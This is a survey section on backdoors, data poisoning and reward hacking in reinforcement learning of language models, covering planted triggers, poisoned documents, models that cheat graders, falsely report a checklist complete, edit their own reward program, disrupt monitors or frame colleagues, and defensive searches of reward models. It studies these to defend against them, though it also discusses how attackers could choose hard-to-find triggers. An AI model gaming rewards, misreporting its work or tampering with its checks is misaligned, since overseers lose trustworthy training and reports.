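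Reinforcement learning can remove the payload if the reward penalizes it, as PPO with a clean reward model did in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Clean reinforcement learning is therefore a weak defense if the backdoor's trigger never appears in training, but a much better one if the trigger does appear and the reward penalizes the payload.

### Describing a flaw to the model in advance

Documents can introduce a behavior without demonstrating it. Two Anthropic studies used documents before further training but tested different things.

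*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) trained a model on documents that attribute made-up biases to reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited biases that they had left out of this training. The model had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models favor, and it got those beliefs from the documents.

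*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) gave models descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in training documents or in the prompt. It then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The cheats exploited flaws in the programs that tested the code, and no biased reward model was involved. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by disrupting a monitor. This is a broader kind of spread than in the first study, because the new behavior went well beyond the cheating that the reward had favored.

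Anthropic ran the second study on its own models and training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated it at Britain's AI Security Institute with four open models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS. They wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, describing three ways to cheat. After training on these, the models knew about the cheats but were mostly no more inclined to use them unless the researchers mildly encouraged it.

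With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In another set of runs, a configuration mistake also added a description of the cheats to the training prompts. All four models then learned to cheat, even though that prompt, taken from the experiments without documents, asked them not to.

The same kind of training reinforced cheating once the prompt mentioned it, which suggests that the GPT-OSS models had failed because they hardly ever tried the cheats. The reward can act on a pattern only when the model produces it, so knowing about the pattern is not enough. Earlier training could also explain the contrast between the two families, since the Olmo models began as base models, whereas OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models to behave as assistants.

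The documents' contribution to the Olmo results is less certain. Golechha and colleagues' baseline used the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. That is the right comparison for the effects of cheating on other behavior, but it can't show how often Olmo would have discovered the cheats without reading about them. The wider misbehavior was also less consistent than Anthropic had reported. In one test, the most affected Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of cases, while other models that learned to cheat changed little. The documents made two of the four models more misaligned even before reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

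With careful wording, the documents can be used to tell whether a model is imitating what it read or pursuing reward. An earlier Anthropic experiment used documents that discussed cheating without demonstrating it. One set described a Claude that never cheats and the other a Claude that often does, so a model trained on them could still copy the character described. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoids this by using documents that describe only what graders or other authorities like, not how any model responds. If the model then changes its code to suit the grader, it is acting on its belief about what earns reward.

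Describing a reward model's planted bias to a policy would seed the pattern only if the policy acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded, and not every policy does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the reward-seeking effect in versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

Poisoned documents can be effective when they state the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues compared such documents with ones that imitated conversations, and in most configurations the prose worked substantially better after clean post-training. They suggest that prose teaches the model a fact it can apply in an unfamiliar format, while a model trained on imitation conversations may depend on their layout. Prose also gives a filter less to detect because it contains no chat formatting.

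### What each kind of access gives an attacker

An attacker who controls only the reward model can't make the policy produce a pattern in the first place, so the choice of pattern matters most. The attacker could estimate how often a pattern already appears by sampling a public model similar to the one the developer will train, although fine-tuning might change the rate.

A policy can also learn the pattern as part of a broader habit. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, most runs learned to switch tools for either all nine tested rules or none. In one run, the policy never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had generalized from its success at switching for other rules. A policy rewarded for recommending products might similarly start naming a brand it had never mentioned.

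The seeding sometimes happens without the attacker's involvement. Golechha and colleagues note that documents about reward hacking could easily get into pretraining data, and may already have done so. A published account of a reward model's bias might have the same effect on a later policy, whoever wrote it. The Olmo and GPT-OSS results suggest that this would help the attacker with some models but not others.

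An attacker who can also alter the data used to train the policy before reinforcement learning can choose a much rarer pattern. The planted examples only have to lead to enough successful groups for reinforcement learning to make the pattern more common. Until then, the pattern can be too rare for an ordinary test to detect.

Whether this attacker also needs to corrupt the reward model depends on the payload. In Zhang's experiment, seeding was enough because the payload, calling an oracle that is always right, earns ordinary reward. Praising an irrelevant brand or helping with a harmful request usually lowers a clean reward model's score, so reinforcement learning can undo the seed. Corrupting the reward prevents this, as in Sanderson and colleagues' runs that poisoned both stages.

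Seeding has a drawback for the attacker. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the impact of the reinforcement learning attack, but the resulting models did 5.2% worse on average on general tasks, which could make a developer suspicious.

Later training may hide that damage. In *Kerkoporta*, fine-tuning on the backdoor lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on one set of terminal tasks from 31.0 to 24.1. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6 and left the backdoor intact. The larger agent recovered less, from 35.8 to 36.5, and remained below its original 40.9. A developer who compares scores only at the end of training could miss the smaller agent's drop, so the time to check is immediately after fine-tuning.

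## Reward flaws that policies found without being shown them

Policies have found reward flaws that nobody had planted or demonstrated. These cases help show which patterns are out of reach when an attacker controls only the reward model. Such an attacker can't seed a pattern, and the gradient argument implies that training will never find a sufficiently rare one. But an answer that looks strange is often only a small change from an ordinary one, so training may still find it.

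### Answers that stop after the opening words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across such a flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from a public dataset. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers as correct.

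Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the starting model gave such answers. But many written solutions begin with these words, so the policy only had to stop after them. Suppose one solution in five starts with such a phrase, and the model stops right after it in one of every 1,000 of those solutions. Then one answer in 5,000 would be empty. The run sampled four answers to each of 30,000 questions, so it would have contained about 24 empty answers even if training had not made them more common.

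The policy also had more than one way to find the flaw. The same judge often accepted the single word "Solution" or even a lone colon. The chances of producing each of these answers add up, so the policy could have found the flaw even if each one was rare.

Once the policy had found an empty answer that worked, the KL penalty did little to stop the policy from using it. If the policy normally got half the questions right, an empty answer that the judge accepted 90% of the time earned 0.4 points more on average than a real attempt. The KL penalty had a strength of 0.01, so making the empty answer 5,000 times as probable would have added a penalty of only 0.01 × ln 5,000, or about 0.09 points.

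### A word that spread beyond its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flaw that was less obvious than the collapsed policy and reached a product. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal had an unintended tendency to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

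The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as common in that personality's responses as in the rest. OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but does not give the starting rate.

The policy could easily find the pattern because it is a single English word and the personality's instructions asked for playful language. A model that writes playful metaphors will sometimes use the word "goblin" without being given any information about the reward.

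OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and suggests a feedback loop in which developers train later models on an earlier model's answers. A behavior that one policy discovers can therefore pass to the next policy by accident. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

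An attacker who plants a bonus for a natural word could benefit from the same loop. Removing the bad reward model would not be enough, because the word would remain in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

### Shortcuts in four test environments

In the first two cases, developers noticed a flaw and worked backward to its cause. For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026), researchers instead built four training environments, each with a known loophole, and did not tell the models to exploit it.

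The models often learned to exploit reward flaws without being shown them. They learned to behave safely only in situations that resembled tests, overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, and change a score field that the environment let them edit.

Language models already copy from their prompts and often sound confident, so both shortcuts probably appeared in some outputs from the start of reinforcement learning and could be reinforced. Changing a score field is less common, but the field was part of the environment and its purpose was easy to guess.

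In some cases, the task score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut spread, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed it. Some shortcuts also passed from one model to another through supervised fine-tuning. In several cases, they were more persistent in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning. Because the researchers planted the loopholes deliberately, the results show that policies can find such flaws, but not how common they are in real training.

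### Learning from failed attempts within one conversation

A model can find some exploits by thinking about why it failed, even when they are too rare to turn up in thousands of separate attempts. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) showed this with four OpenAI models, now well out of date, on tasks from an earlier Anthropic study. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that everything on the launch checklist was done for an expensive training run already in progress. The model can open the checklist and see that some of its own items are unfinished. It earns a reward of 1 for reporting that the list is complete and −1 otherwise.

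With a single attempt per conversation, GPT-4o mini never made the false report in 10,240 attempts. GPT-4o made it in 0.2% of 1,024 attempts and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. The researchers then showed each model its reward after a failed attempt, asked it to reflect on how to do better, and had it try again with the earlier attempts still in its context. They did not change the model's weights. With this setup, GPT-4o mini found the exploit in 2% of conversations, and the rate for the other models was as high as 97%.

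Extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. It had no successes in 10,240 attempts, so its success rate per attempt was below about one in 3,400, with 95% confidence. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in less than 0.3% of conversations.

In the hardest task, the model had to edit the program that calculated its own reward. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini ever did this through reflection alone.

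McKee-Reid and colleagues also used reflection to produce training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its successful attempts at one task, moved on to a harder task, and repeated the process. In two of three such runs, the final model edited its reward program on a single attempt, though very rarely. No model trained without reflection did so, but the comparison is weak because two of the three runs without reflection ended early, when the model had found fewer than ten successes to train on. Those two runs are still examples of training failing because the model discovered too little.

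The setup made the exploits easier to find than they would be in most training. The instructions told the models that they were in reinforcement learning and where to find the training code, and no honest answer could earn the high reward. In ordinary PPO, the policy also doesn't see its score while it writes. Agents are closer to the experimental setup because they often receive test results or error messages mid-task and can adjust to them.

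### Why reasoning helps with some patterns and not others

A model that reasons before it answers produces a chain of thought z and then an answer y. The sampling rate of the answer is

q(y) = the sum over all z of P(z) × P(y | z),

where P(z) is the probability of the chain of thought and P(y | z) is the probability of the answer after it. An answer can therefore become much more common if some plausible line of reasoning leads to it.

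Suppose a model falsely reports that it has finished a checklist once in 100,000 answers when it doesn't think about the grader. If 1% of its chains of thought include the idea that only a report of "complete" earns a high score, and the model acts on that idea one time in ten, the rate rises at least 100-fold, to 0.1% or more, before any training has rewarded the false report.

The idea is enough because the model can already write the answer. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns, from documents, that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in code. The model gets this belief from the documents but needs no help writing the code.

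A secret string differs from these flaws because a policy could infer that its reward model gives a bonus for some hidden code and still not be able to work out the code. If the code were 11 random capital letters, like the canary signatures, and a policy put a different guess into each of 100,000 answers, its chance of including the right one would be about one in 37 billion. Reflecting on failed guesses would help little, because each one rules out only one string.

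If the reward gave partial credit for each correctly placed letter, the policy could try letters one position at a time and would need at most 286 attempts. An agent could also copy the string if it can open its training code or a document that contains the string.

### Natural, inferable and arbitrary patterns

How hard a pattern is to find depends on how predictable each part is from the text before it, not on length alone. "Let's solve this problem step by step" has seven words, but each word makes the next one likely. If the first word has a probability of 5% and each of the others 70%, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.6%. Seven random capital letters, however, match a given string only once in 8 billion tries.

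A policy can find a pattern because it is natural, like an opener or a goblin metaphor, or because the task suggests it, like the false report about the checklist. The second kind can be absent from thousands of samples and still appear once a model reasons about what the grader checks. A defender who rarely sees a pattern when sampling short answers without feedback may therefore underestimate what a reasoning agent will find.

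A brand name falls between these cases and a random string in how hard it is to discover. Nothing in an ordinary task suggests that the reward model favors Tesla over other companies, so a policy can't infer the target. But there are few enough well-known brands that a policy could find the right one by chance. If there are 10,000 and a policy names one at random in each answer, it will name the target about ten times in 100,000 answers.

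A long random string has none of these advantages. No policy described here found one without a copy from the prompt, an earlier training stage or some other source. That fits the gradient argument, but the evidence is one-sided. Developers learn about flaws when policies exploit them, so the known cases can't show what share of reward flaws goes undiscovered.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) shows that training can also make a policy explore less, so it may not find even a pattern that is easy to reach.

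### Searching the reward model directly

Anyone who can run the reward model can search for bad answers that it scores highly, so a defender can look for flaws before a policy finds them.

For very short answers, the search can be exhaustive. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Such a search would find a one-token trigger that worked on this prompt, even if a policy rarely wrote it.

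Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token answers. A computer that scored 10,000 answers a second would need 13 seconds for all the single tokens, 19 days for the pairs and more than 6,000 years for the triples. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues started with some text and used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.

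They also found that the reward models overvalued frequent tokens. If that holds for longer answers, ordinary training tends to leave flaws where policies are most likely to find them. An attacker can instead choose a string that policies are unlikely to find.

REFORM, a method from Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), searches for longer answers by using the reward model's scores to help choose each token. To find bad answers with high scores, it first trains a policy on comparisons with the labels reversed, so that the policy tends to write answers people would reject. At each position, the reward model scores the text so far with each of this policy's five most probable next tokens added, and REFORM keeps the token with the best combination of score and probability. A 100-token answer takes only 500 scores.

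The result counts as a failure of the reward model if it scores above the answer people preferred. In one example, a badly misspelled answer to a request for help with stealing personal data scored 6.0, while the preferred answer scored 3.4. REFORM also searches in the other direction for good answers with low scores. It then adds the failures to the training data with correct labels and trains a new reward model.

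Pathmanathan and Huang report that this improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average. They tested it by making answers wordier and by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words, then measuring how far the reward model's accuracy fell. The repaired models were slightly less robust to capitalization than the originals. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Policies trained with the repaired reward model wrote text of similar quality and were slightly less harmful.

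REFORM's search clearly beat simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. It was less impressive at finding bad answers with high scores, the kind of flaw that matters most here. Random changes and prompts to another language model also found these, and REFORM missed some. Pathmanathan and Huang found more of the missed failures when they considered ten or more tokens at each position, but the answers became less readable. They kept the limit at five so that meaningless text would not enter the training data.

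### Would the search reach a planted string?

Pathmanathan and Huang studied flaws left by ordinary training, not planted triggers, so whether their method would find a planted trigger has to be inferred from how it works. The search is limited to the top five tokens at each position, which keeps the answers readable but would almost certainly exclude a random string, the kind of text an attacker is most likely to choose. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a token chosen at random has a one in 6,400 chance of being among the top five, and every token in the string would have to be among them.

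Removing the limit would not solve the problem. The search picks one token at a time, so it finds a string only if the first few tokens already raise the score. If the reward model gives the bonus only for the complete string, the right first token scores no better than thousands of others. Gradient-based searches have a similar weakness, although a reward model trained on a string may react to parts of it in ways they could detect. Planting strings of different lengths in reward models and running both kinds of search would show how often this happens.

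A brand name or a stock phrase is a more realistic target for REFORM, because its words can be among the likely continuations. A defender who already knows one rewarded phrase can also look for similar ones. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts and selected some of those closest in meaning to their openers. One of these, "Let's do this step by step.", made GPT-4o accept an empty answer to half of the problems in a school arithmetic set.

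Pathmanathan and Huang argue that odd artifacts in high-scoring answers need not worry developers much, since the reward can't guide a policy toward artifacts the policy doesn't produce. That is reasonable for a random string in a single run, but less reassuring for openers and goblins, which the policies did produce, or for a reward model that developers reuse with a policy someone has seeded.

When the trigger is an arbitrary string, the training data is a better place to start looking for it than the reward model, because an attacker who poisons comparisons has to put the string into many of them. A defender could list 10,000 unusual strings that recur in the preferred answers, insert each into 100 ordinary answers and look for a jump in the score. Scoring the resulting million answers would take less than two minutes at 10,000 a second.

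Developers who download a reward model may not have its training data. They could compare its token embeddings with those of the model it was trained from, much as contestants did to recover prompt-side triggers from several backdoored models. But ordinary reward training also changes many embeddings, so with only one suspect model, the trigger's tokens may not stand out.
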